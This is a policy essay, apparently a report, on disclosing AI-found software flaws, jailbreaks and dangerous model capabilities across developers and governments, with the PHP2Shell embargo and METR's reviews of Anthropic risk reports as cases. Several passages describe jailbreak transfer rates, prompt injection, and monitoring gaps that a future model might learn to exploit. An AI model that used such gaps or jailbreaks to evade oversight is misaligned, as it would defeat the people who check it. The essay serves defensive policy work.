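On 14 July 2026 the US government launched Gold Eagle, a voluntary clearinghouse that brings together AI developers and companies that run essential services. President Trump had ordered it in June. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, its job is to coordinate who scans which software for flaws, confirm the flaws found, and help decide which patches should go out first.

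Gold Eagle's membership is unclear. White House (2026) refers to "open-source software partners", while Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), a Reuters report, says developers of open-source AI models take part. People who maintain open-source software need to hear about flaws to fix them, while developers of open models might need to hear what other companies' models can do. The White House's cyber director did not tell Reuters which developers had joined. The White House said in July that Gold Eagle was already taking in and prioritising vulnerabilities, but gave no numbers.

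Gold Eagle deals with flaws that AI models find in other software, not with dangers in the models themselves. If Model M discovered an unknown flaw during its test, the clearinghouse could help get it patched. But the clearinghouse has no stated role in warning anyone that a model with Model M's abilities will go on sale next month. The announcement does not mention sharing with foreign governments.

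Other proposals are broader. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an ISAC devoted to AI security threats. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) argued for an AI threat fusion centre, where intelligence agencies and others would pool what they know. In November 2026 the president's AI task force discussed national standards for developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, according to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026). The task force also considered how to let banks, energy companies and emergency services report attacks without fear of legal consequences.

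ISACs can send out warnings about models without waiting for a new centre, because they already reach the people who have to act on them. A new centre would be more useful for the detailed parts of a finding, which only a few dozen specialists at developers and testing institutes can use. It should be small, require its members to contribute, and publish audited figures on what they share. It would also need to admit foreign institutes from the start, and Congress would have to extend the 2015 Act's protections to what American companies tell those institutes.

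## Who should be told first about a flaw that many models share?

An ISAC can tell a hospital that attacks are coming, but the hospital usually can't repair its software, let alone change how an AI model behaves. Security researchers therefore first tell the people who can fix a flaw, then tell the public once it is fixed or an agreed period has passed, a practice they call coordinated disclosure. It works best when one company is responsible for the flaw and can repair it. For many flaws in AI models, no single company is responsible, because the same trick works on several companies' models.

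### From report to publication

Suppose that Model M, during its test, discovers an unknown flaw in a popular piece of network software. Coordinated disclosure would go like this:

1. The institute sends the software's maker a private report, with enough evidence to reproduce the flaw.
2. The maker triages the report, which means checking that the flaw is real and judging how urgent it is.
3. The maker writes a fix and checks that it breaks nothing else.
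4. Under an embargo, everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it secret while companies that build on the software prepare their own updates.
5. The maker releases the fix, and the maker or the institute publishes a description of the flaw.

The person who reports a flaw usually sets a deadline at the start and may publish when it passes, even if the maker has done nothing.

| Who sets the deadline | Usual limit |
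|---|---|
| CERT Coordination Center, at Carnegie Mellon University | 45 days |
| Google's Project Zero | 90 days, or 7 if attackers are already using the flaw; up to 30 more before it publishes details of a flaw the maker has fixed |
| Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative | 120 days |
| The private mailing list for distributors of Linux | 14 days |

Without a deadline, a maker has little reason to fix a flaw quickly. Ashish Arora and colleagues estimated in 2010 that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. But publishing before a fix exists also helps attackers, so most deadlines allow several weeks. Once attackers are using the flaw, secrecy mainly keeps defenders from learning about it, which is why Project Zero then shortens its deadline to a week.

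### A secret that a hundred companies have to keep

Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has handled flaws in code that many companies use. It works out which companies a flaw affects, contacts each of them, helps them talk to each other and to the person who found the flaw, and proposes one publication date. They need a common date because once one company releases its fix, attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw while other companies' customers are still exposed.

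The hardest decision is whom to include. If the coordinator leaves out a company, that company's customers will be unprotected on publication day, but each added company could leak the flaw. In 2017 researchers found the Spectre and Meltdown flaws in most modern processors. Chipmakers and large technology companies kept them secret for about six months, until the story broke in January 2018, a few days before the planned disclosure. The group was so closed that even CERT/CC learned about the flaws from the public announcement.

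The group was much larger in October 2026, when two critical flaws came to light in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) says PHP's developers had seen signs of one of them in 2024. Every fix they considered had serious side effects, and nobody had shown that an attacker could use the flaw, so the work stalled repeatedly. On 11 August 2026, the security firm Calif and OpenAI separately reported the same underlying problem, and Calif showed that attackers could use it to take over a server. By October, close to 100 vendors were working under the embargo, according to a Foundation board member's account in Barnes (2026), *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*.

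On 20 October a user of the forum Hacker News posted the flaws' reference numbers and the range of PHP versions they affected, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*. The user later apologised and said they had heard the news from a contact and had not known about any embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. Other people were leaking too. An embargo binds only those who have agreed to it, so one remark to an outsider can end it.

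The PHP team released its patches the next day, 71 days after the August reports. Poireault says this was the original target date, but the Foundation says the first trouble came two days before the target date, and Barnes says the team had moved the release up by a day. The original date was therefore probably 22 October.

### Who may end an embargo?

Chainguard, a company that supplies secured versions of open-source software, published fixed versions of PHP more than six hours before the coordinated release. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that other security firms had confirmed attacks and that the usual guidelines allow early release in that case. Nils Adermann, a Foundation board member, replied that people had only been probing, without success, and that Chainguard had acted without talking to the PHP team. Barnes sides with Adermann, arguing that someone is always probing.

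Lorenc had more reason to worry than that suggests. Amazon later said its decoy servers had recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, and several more in the hours before Chainguard acted (Poireault, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*). It was unclear whether any would have worked on a real website. Even so, Chainguard should have pressed the PHP team to release the patches to everyone at once. By acting alone, it protected users of its own versions but gave attackers a head start against everyone else.

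The PHP team had reserved the right to publish early if it saw evidence of active exploitation, but the companies evidently disagreed about what counted as evidence. AI institutes could avoid a similar dispute by naming one person who can end an embargo and agreeing in advance what would justify ending it.

Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, concludes that the embargo "largely held" and that coordinated disclosure worked. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that by 26 October a Dutch research group's sensors had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from about 70 countries, but the confirmed successes were on a researcher's deliberately vulnerable servers. Two days later Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported that China-linked hackers had used the flaws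 to compromise 24 firewalls and get into a network linked to the US government. This breach was serious, but far from the mass hacking that many had feared. The embargo may be only part of the reason, because the flaws were also hard to exploit.

Chainguard's discovery is a worse sign for future embargoes. Lorenc says that on 16 October a researcher told the company only that something was coming in PHP. That night Chainguard found the flaw using its own tools and a frontier AI model with a basic prompt. Whoever attacked Amazon's decoys the next day may have stolen the details or found the flaw the same way.

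If a hint about where to look is now enough to find a flaw, then naming the software is dangerous. An institute that told ten governments "Model M has found a serious flaw in this brand of firewall" would give away much of the secret, even if it withheld the exploit. Embargoes will probably have to be shorter, and coordinators should tell most recipients only when the fix is nearly ready.

### Thousands of reports, few fixes

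Shorter embargoes require faster fixes, and AI is already finding flaws faster than people can repair them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI models have found in other people's software. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), the security firm VulnCheck, which was critical of the project, counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. That is a fix rate of about 4%. The true rate may be higher, since some reports were probably recent and a maintainer can fix a flaw without anyone updating the ledger, but it would have to be many times higher to be reassuring.

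Many maintainers are volunteers or tiny teams, and they have to weed out bad reports. The PHP Foundation says that between July and mid-October the PHP team published 15 vulnerabilities and had to check over 100 other reports that were mistaken, repeated an earlier one or described something nobody could reproduce.

A 90-day deadline makes little sense for a backlog like this. If Anthropic enforced it, attackers would get details of thousands of unfixed flaws, but waiving it could leave those flaws open for years while other people found them with AI models. A company that can find 5,000 flaws should send a tested patch with each report, start with the most dangerous ones, and help pay for the maintainers' time. An institute that uses Model M to search for flaws should do the same.

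### Why AI models don't fit the usual sequence

Some AI flaws can be reported privately to the developer before they are published. In 2023 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found a way to make ChatGPT reveal pieces of its training data. They told OpenAI, waited 90 days and then published.

Often, though, there is no complete fix to wait for. A software patch can usually remove a flaw for good, but a model trained to resist one jailbreak may still be vulnerable to a slightly different version. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in material that a model reads, might never be fully fixable. A partial fix can also create new problems, such as making the model refuse harmless requests, so Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, want developers to check each fix for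 them. An embargo that ends only when the flaw is gone could therefore last forever. It would be better to end it on a fixed date, or once the developer's filters stop most attempts.

A flaw found in one model may also exist in rival models. Andy Zou and colleagues showed this in 2023 with jailbreaks they developed on small open models. The same jailbreaks succeeded up to 84% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 66% of the time against Google's PaLM 2, but only 2.1% of the time against Anthropic's Claude. These models are old now, but the results still show how much vulnerability to the same technique can vary between developers. A researcher can't tell by testing one model which others have the flaw, and a developer that receives a report has little commercial reason to warn its competitors. A testing institute is better placed to do so because it can try the technique on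 several companies' models and then notify only the developers whose models are vulnerable.

Flaws in open-weight models are even harder to deal with. Once people have downloaded a model, the developer can publish a safer version but can't change or recall the copies, and someone who wants to misuse the model will keep the old one. PHP has a milder version of this problem, because versions 8.1 and older will get no official fix, but a website's owner can upgrade. Giving the model's developer 90 days of secrecy would do little about the copies already downloaded. The companies that host the model for customers can add filters, so they should hear at about the same time as the developer.

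### One report, many recipients

In practice, the person who finds a shared flaw has to work out whom to tell and then fill in a different form for each recipient. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, cybersecurity bodies and public databases. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC.

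Eight of the 12 systems coordinate with other organisations in some way, but the study found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when their models could plausibly have the same flaw. Nine systems allow public disclosure, and only 3 let people report anonymously. The reporting forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Most asked for the model's name but not its version or how the reporter had accessed it, details that developers said they needed to fix a problem. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the flaw was already public or about to be.

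The team's answer is an open-source form, also called FLARE-AI. It has six required fields and up to 30 in all, and works as follows:

1. Three yes-or-no questions establish whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. For such material, which can be illegal even to possess, the form gives guidance on where to go and does not accept the report.
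2. The form then asks only the questions that fit the case and suggests recipients, including the developers of any models the person has named.
3. The person can download the finished report, or choose from dozens of developers, security agencies and databases and send it to all of them at once.

Computers can sort the report, and FLARE-AI does not store it centrally. Longpre and colleagues recognise that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. They have tried prototypes with researchers who had found real flaws, but have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes.

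A form that sends each flaw report to many recipients at once would probably bring in more reports, because it saves people so much work. But sending a working jailbreak to dozens of recipients would repeat the PHP embargo's main weakness, with less control over who joins. For dangerous flaws, the form should first send a short description, and share the steps to reproduce the flaw only with developers who need them. The form also does not produce reports in the format that regulators such as the EU AI Office require, so a developer could not use it to meet its legal duties.

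### Protecting the people who report

An institute tests Model M with the developer's permission, but an outside researcher who tries to get round a model's safeguards may be breaking its terms of service, and could lose their account or face a lawsuit. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), an earlier paper by Longpre and many of the same colleagues, argues that these risks drive away the people most likely to find what developers have missed. It calls for standard flaw reports, a body to pass them on to everyone affected, and disclosure programmes that cover many kinds of flaw and include a safe harbour for researchers who act in good faith.

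Software security researchers already have some protection from legal action. Many companies promise not to sue researchers who follow their rules, and since 2022 the US Justice Department's policy has been not to charge people under the main computer crime law for good-faith security research. That policy may not help someone who tests whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, because the research is about safety, not security. It also doesn't stop a company from closing a researcher's account.

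Criminals could also try to claim a safe harbour meant for researchers, because to a developer, someone testing whether a model will help with a cyberattack looks just like someone planning one. The safe harbour can deal with most of this problem by basing protection on people's conduct rather than their motives. Researchers would have to use only their own accounts and data, stop once they have shown that the flaw exists, report it promptly and respect a reasonable embargo. For the most dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, developers could fairly ask researchers to register before they start. Without a safe harbour, a researcher's safest choices are to say nothing or to post the jailbreak anonymously, and both are worse for the developer.

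### When should governments hear?

Governments can warn hospitals and protect their own networks, but many also break into other people's networks. Telling them about a flaw before a fix exists is therefore risky. The EU, China and the United States have each dealt with this differently.

| Rule | Which flaws | Deadline | Who learns of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act; reporting duty in force since 11 September 2026 | Those that attackers are already exploiting in products on the EU market | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report within 14 days of a fix | National cyber response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, through a single platform |
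| China's rules on network product vulnerabilities, 2021 | Any that a maker learns of in its own products | 48 hours | The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology |
| US Vulnerabilities Equities Process | Those that federal agencies know about and the maker does not | None for the whole process | A board of agencies, which decides whether to tell the maker |

The European and Chinese rules make companies tell the government about flaws, while the American process governs whether the government tells companies about flaws it knows of. Under the charter the White House published in 2017, officials weigh a flaw's value for spying and law enforcement against how widely people use the product, how much damage the flaw could do and how likely others are to find it. In 2023 the government disclosed 39 flaws, 10 of which it had chosen to keep secret in earlier years. It did not reveal how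 many it was still keeping secret.

The danger of keeping software flaws secret is well documented. The National Security Agency used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years, until it lost control of its hacking tools. The agency warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017. In April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tools. In May, the WannaCry attack used the flaw to lock computers around the world, disrupting about a third of England's hospital trusts.

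China's rule raises the most direct fear that a government will use reported flaws for attacks. Microsoft said in 2022 that Chinese state hackers were using a growing number of previously unknown flaws, and that the reporting rule had probably contributed. In 2023 Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, writing for the Atlantic Council, traced how reports to the ministry could reach China's main civilian intelligence service. Neither showed that hackers had used a particular flaw because a company reported it, but the state has a clear incentive to use the reports this way. The government also enforces its claim to early notice. After an Alibaba engineer found the Log4Shell flaw in 2021 and told the software's maintainers, the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business because it had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry.

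More than 50 security experts raised a similar fear about the European law in a 2023 open letter. They warned that dozens of agencies would share a running list of unpatched flaws, which spies could use or steal, and asked for an explicit ban on offensive use. The final law has no such ban, but it lets a national team delay passing a notice to other countries in exceptional cases and does not require companies to include a working exploit in the notice.

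The best reply to these fears is that governments can't protect anyone from a flaw they don't know about. The Wall Street Journal reported that Intel told some Chinese companies, including Alibaba, about Meltdown and Spectre before it told the US government. American officials then had to catch up. In the PHP case, the EU's response team and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to get ready to patch, and the EU team advised those that couldn't patch immediately to consider isolating their systems. Neither body needed to publish details of the flaws to give this advice.

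The EU's trigger is the most sensible of the three because when attackers are already using a flaw, a government's defenders gain the most from hearing about it and its offensive side gains less. If nobody seems to be exploiting a flaw, governments should usually hear about it shortly before the fix comes out. Withholding the technical details for longer offers less protection than it used to, since an intelligence agency with a frontier model could probably do what Chainguard did overnight.

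None of these rules was designed for jailbreaks, and it is unclear how far the European and Chinese ones cover them. China's could still affect AI disclosure, because Chinese companies make the best open-weight models. If a way round Model M's safeguards also works on one of those models, its developer, once told, may have to report it to the Chinese government within two days. Not telling the developer would leave the model's users exposed, many of them outside China. The least bad choice is probably to tell the developer late, with just enough time to prepare a fix before publication.

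### The order for Model M

The institute's file on Model M contains several pieces of information that different people can act on, so no single recipient should be the first to receive every piece.

| Part of the finding | Who hears first | Who hears next |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw that Model M found in network software | The software's maker, the same day | CERT/CC, if several companies use the code; governments and operators when the fix is nearly ready |
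| A way round Model M's safeguards | Model M's developer | Developers and hosts of other models on which the institute has confirmed that it works |
| Model M's ability to break into company networks | Model M's developer, which can delay the launch | Other governments and network operators, within days |

The developer cannot patch a model's ability to break into networks in 90 days. Better safeguards would help, but attackers may get round them, so network operators have to prepare as well. The institute should give the developer a few days to check the result and correct any mistakes, then send its warning even if the developer hasn't decided what to do about the launch.

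## How much can be said about a dangerous capability without teaching it?

The institute's warning about Model M could help an attacker even if it contained no prompts, code or instructions. Someone planning an attack has to choose a model, decide which step to use it for, and find a way past its safeguards. Suppose there are five models, six steps and ten known ways past the safeguards, or 300 combinations to try. A warning that names the model cuts this to 60. If it also names the step where the model helped most, only 10 are left.

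This help matters most when each failed attempt is slow and expensive, as in biology, but it can matter in software too. Chainguard found the PHP flaw overnight after hearing only that something was coming.

A report can also give people new ideas for misusing a model, which specialists call an attention hazard. The size of this hazard depends on what is already public. AISI has reported that two OpenAI models can break into its hardest simulated network, so attackers would learn little from hearing that one more model can hack. They would learn much more from the first announcement that a model can help with a particular step in making a biological weapon.

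### Who gets which details

The most developed answer so far is tiered reporting, which gives different readers different amounts of detail. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum proposed three tiers for tests of whether AI could help someone cause biological harm. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* divides the information like this:

| Tier | Who may read it | What it includes |
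|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | The research question, an outline of the method, the models tested, the main findings, the study's limits and a harmless example task |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Detailed accounts of who might cause harm and how, full methods and analysis, an outline of the elicitation |
| 3 | Those responsible for guarding against the danger, mainly the developer and sometimes government agencies | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data, private test sets |

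The tier can change with the result. For example, evaluators should normally name the model they tested, but not if it is unreleased and the results would significantly help someone cause biological harm. Some of the experts the Forum consulted want more openness when an evaluator claims that a model *cannot* do something dangerous. Publishing the evidence is less risky in that case, and outsiders have more need to check it, because a dangerous model could go on sale if the claim is wrong.

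Letting the result decide the tier has a drawback that the Forum does not discuss. If evaluators name only the models that pass, readers will soon infer that the others failed. Evaluators could avoid this by publishing the same short form for every model, on a date set before the test. They could give the extra evidence for an all-clear to trusted reviewers.

The Forum's experts disagreed about whether evaluators should publish their elicitation techniques. Many wanted them to, but there was no consensus, so the techniques went into tier 2. The Forum suggests that evaluators could still publish how many hours they spent, or general approaches such as giving the model tools. A foreign regulator could then at least tell whether a low score came from a serious attempt.

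Canada's 2026 guidance, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, sets a minimum for what evaluators should disclose about any kind of test: its purpose, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty in the results, and any conflicts of interest. The guidance comes from ISED, the government department that houses Canada's AI safety institute. Under it, evaluators should withhold dangerous test questions and jailbreak methods from the public, but they can describe how they built and checked the questions, perhaps with invented examples.

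The full guidance allows more sharing with foreign regulators than AISI's short summary suggests. It distinguishes between the public, trusted actors such as governments, and developers. Evaluators may send jailbreak methods securely to trustworthy parties with a role in improving safety, and ISED names members of the international testing network as an example. The Forum would keep such methods in tier 3. Its trusted networks might learn that some model has a weakness, but not which model or what the weakness is.

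A foreign regulator could do very little with that, so the Canadian rule is better for governments. But it would let a jailbreak go to all ten members of the network, any of which could leak it. The guidance also mentions vetting and a need to know, and an institute should apply both to each recipient, even if the recipient is a member of the network.

The Forum would allow wider sharing of a weakness once the developer has patched it, or after a preset time such as 12 months. A fixed date suits a jailbreak better than a capability like Model M's. Open-weight models are only months behind, so after a year anyone might be able to download a model as capable as Model M, and the elicitation techniques might work on it. The institute should check for this before it releases the techniques.

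### Model M in three versions

Here is how the institute might write its conclusion for three groups of readers, with invented numbers:

| Reader | What the institute writes |
|---|---|
| Network operators now, the public after launch | "Model M can substantially help someone break into company networks if its safeguards fail. Install outstanding security updates before it launches, and restrict remote access." |
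| Foreign regulators and testing institutes | "With the filters off, people of modest skill took over our simulated network in 14 of 20 attempts using Model M, and in none of 20 without it. The median cost was $200. Nobody was watching the network for intruders." |
| The developer, and any institute repeating the test | "Most of the improvement came at this step, after we used this technique. The prompts, tools and transcripts are attached." |

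A hospital that reads the operators' version can decide to install updates this week instead of next month, but it can't tell whether the danger justifies shutting down a system its doctors use. The institute should therefore state plainly how urgent the danger is.

A foreign regulator needs the numbers, and needs to know how uncertain they are, to decide whether to order emergency measures or press the developer to delay the launch. With only 20 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for Model M's success rate runs from about 48% to 85%. The sentence about intruders matters as much as the score, because a bank with a good security team may be much safer than the simulated network. None of this explains how to carry out the attack, although the low cost might encourage some attackers to try.

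The developer needs the full version to improve its filters, and a second institute needs it to check the first one's work for mistakes. The words "this step" and "this technique" stand for the most dangerous details in the file, and the other two groups can make their decisions without those details.

### When the finding is classified

A government can also classify a finding, which legally restricts who may read it. Under the 2009 executive order on classification, American officials may classify information that the government owns, produces or controls if its release could damage national security. They mark it Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to the expected damage. A reader must have a security clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know the information. The order forbids officials to classify something just to avoid embarrassment or restrain competition,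 so a developer's commercial worries are not a sufficient reason.

If the American testing centre had tested Model M, officials could classify the result even though the developer supplied the model. The developer's engineers would then need security clearances to fix the problem, and many AI researchers are foreign citizens, who generally can't get them. The company might hear that its model had failed without learning why.

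Nuclear information is under a stricter rule. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 treats all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons as "Restricted Data" until the government declassifies it. No official has to classify it first, so lawyers call it "born secret". The government has applied the rule even to private citizens. In 1979 it persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no clearance and had pieced the article together from unclassified sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, so no higher court decided how broadly the rule applies.

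If a model worked out part of a weapon design during a test, its answer could therefore be secret as soon as it appeared. A tester without a clearance might not realise this, and could break the law by emailing the answer to the developer to ask. Sharing it with an ally would also be hard, because the Act allows the government to give Restricted Data to another country only under a special agreement. Britain has had a broad agreement since 1958, but it was written for weapons programmes rather than AI testing, and most members of the testing network have nothing comparable.

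The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, has partly solved this problem. It tested Anthropic's Claude in a secure setting, then gave the company a list of warning signs that its engineers could use to build a filter for dangerous nuclear questions. Anthropic announced the filter in August 2025. The engineers could improve the model's safeguards without seeing the secrets behind the list, but they had to trust that the list was right.

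American intelligence agencies write some reports with a "tear line". The text below the line leaves out the most sensitive details, so people with a lower clearance, or none, can read it. A testing institute should write its warning to operators the same way, before anyone classifies the rest of the file. Otherwise the warning may have to wait for an official to declassify it.

### What METR saw and the public did not

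Companies also redact their own findings, and an outside reviewer who has read the redacted parts can tell the public whether they matter. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), for example, concluded that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend). Anthropic published a redacted version and gave METR the internal one.

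In October, METR staff members Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

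The examples that Anthropic withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public version would therefore have overestimated the monitoring.

According to a security blogger's post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic left some monitoring weaknesses out of the public version of its risk report to keep them out of search indexes and training data. This is a sensible precaution, since a future model that had read about the gaps might learn to use them, and it need not mean that Anthropic was hiding its failures. But the details with the best security reason for secrecy are often the least flattering, so a developer that redacts its safeguards' weaknesses in good faith will still make the safeguards look stronger than they are.

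The public has to take several things on trust. METR could describe the withheld examples only in general terms, so nobody else can judge whether they justify its conclusion. METR worked only from Anthropic's report, so it had to trust that the company had chosen and described the evidence fairly. Anthropic also had the right to redact or veto METR's review. Jurkovic and colleagues state that the company did neither, and that its comments led only to minor changes that did not affect their conclusions.

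Five days before that review came out, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR would get access much like an employee's. METR used this deeper access to study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in November. This review was better informed but even harder for outsiders to check. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster.

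*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of what such redactions can hide. The public risk report put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. The public sentence was consistent with the private estimate, but most readers would have taken it to mean well short of double. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive.

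### Partial details and unchecked claims

Security specialists worry that details that are harmless separately can be dangerous together, as Morland's were. The executive order on classification lets officials classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal something that needs protection. With Model M, Britain might publish the model's name, Japan the kind of network it broke into, and Canada the fact that a larger computing budget made a big difference. All three governments could follow their own rules and still, between them, give an attacker most of what the institute was trying to hide.

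Many researchers are more worried about claims that nobody can test. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgment. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make claims precise enough for an auditor to verify. If so, confirming that a company followed its own method does not show that the method works, and other scientists have to be able to criticise it.

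METR's earlier work supports this. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". The error was small, but someone who saw only the summary could hardly have caught it. METR also found that the report's evidence didn't adequately support its conclusion, and agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence that appeared later.

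The two worries mostly concern different parts of a file. The evidence in that survey would hardly teach anyone to do harm, and neither would sample sizes, scoring rules or error rates, so evaluators should publish them by default. The specialists have the stronger case on working exploits, jailbreaks and the steps at which a model gives the most help. The hard cases are in between, especially elicitation, where a sentence that shows a test was serious can also reveal to an attacker what to try.

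### How to redact and still be believed

A short statement of what is missing has almost no downside. METR has the right to disclose whether Anthropic used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended significantly on what it removed. METR's earlier study of four companies, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), opens by stating that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. In November METR went further and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

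An AI institute should add three things to such a statement:

- whether it removed each passage because it was dangerous or because it was commercially sensitive
- whether the missing material would make a reader more worried or less
- when someone will reconsider the decision

The direction is the most useful of these. The October review was valuable largely because readers learned, without seeing any of the hidden examples, that those examples made Anthropic's monitoring look worse.

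An independent reviewer also has to read the whole file and be free to object to the redactions. For its pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) showed all the redacted text to METR and an internal review team, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. That is good practice, but the company chose the reviewers. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR's staff have close social ties to AI companies and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. The access problem is more serious. METR's reviews are worth having, since it has published conclusions that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic, but a reviewer that a company can dismiss is a weak basis for another government's decisions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, can also demand an outside audit of the risk reports.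 It had not done so when The Next Web published *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

Governments could do better by giving security clearance to each other's reviewers. A Japanese specialist with the right clearance could read Model M's transcripts in London, take no copy, and tell Tokyo whether they support the conclusion. Tokyo would then have to trust its own specialist instead of a British summary. Before the visit, Britain would need to promise that it would not change the specialist's verdict, though it could remove dangerous details from the advice. Many countries have too few such specialists to do this alone, but several could share one.

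The testing network should keep a list of what each member has already released about each model, so that members can avoid publishing details that reveal too much when combined. Before Canada published its remark about computing budgets, an official could look up Model M, see what Britain and Japan had said, and leave the remark out. The list would contain only published facts and warnings already sent to operators, but members should still restrict access to it, because an attacker could find all those details in one place.

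## Can regulators compare results without handing over the data?

A specialist who visits London to check Model M's transcripts still has to see them. Cryptography can sometimes let two governments check facts about each other's files without seeing or transferring them.

### Sealing a result before anyone sees it

Suppose Britain and Japan have both tested Model M and want to know whether they independently got the same score. If Britain reveals its score first, Japan could change its own to match. They can avoid this with a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope by fixing a score before it is revealed.

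A commitment relies on a hash function, a public formula that turns any document into a short string of characters called a hash. The same document always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from a good hash function's output, or to find two documents with the same hash. Britain and Japan each publish a hash of their result, and reveal the results only after both hashes are out. Anyone can then recompute the hashes to check that neither side changed its answer.

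This simple version isn't safe, because the result is too easy to guess. In 20 attempts, Model M can succeed anywhere from 0 to 20 times, so Japan could hash all 21 possible results and see which hash matches Britain's.

The remedy is to add a long random number to the result before hashing it:

commitment = Hash(M ‖ R)

Here M is the result, R is the random number, and ‖ means that one follows the other. Britain keeps R secret until the reveal. If R is 256 bits long, Japan would have to try up to 21 × 2²⁵⁶ combinations of M and R, far more than any computer could try. *A Sealed-bid Auction with Fund Binding* (2022) uses the same formula to let bidders commit to a price.

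*PrivaDE* (2025) gives the formal test of whether a commitment hides its contents. An attacker chooses two messages, sees a commitment to one of them, and guesses which it is. The commitment passes if the attacker does essentially no better than chance. A bare hash fails because the attacker can hash both messages and compare the results with the commitment.

Anthropic's public ledger of software flaws already uses hashes, and it held 7,349 of them on 2 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). By the company's count, maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws it had reported, nearly three times VulnCheck's figure.

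Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that each hash covers a full report, including the steps to reproduce the flaw. The listed contents don't include a random number, but a long technical report is very hard to guess even without one. Until Anthropic has told the maintainers, the public sees only the hash and a date. The software's name appears when the disclosure period ends.

A hash can prove that someone had a document, but not that the document was right. In November Anthropic lowered three of its totals after finding that many reported flaws were duplicates of others on its list. The ledger's dates come from Anthropic's records and can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared. An institute that wants to prove it knew about Model M before launch should give the hash to someone else on the day.

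An institute could also cheat by recording hashes of two findings, one that Model M is dangerous and one that it is safe, and later revealing only the finding that turned out to be right. Anthropic never removes a hash from its ledger, and institutes should adopt the same rule so that everyone can see which hashes still have no revealed finding.

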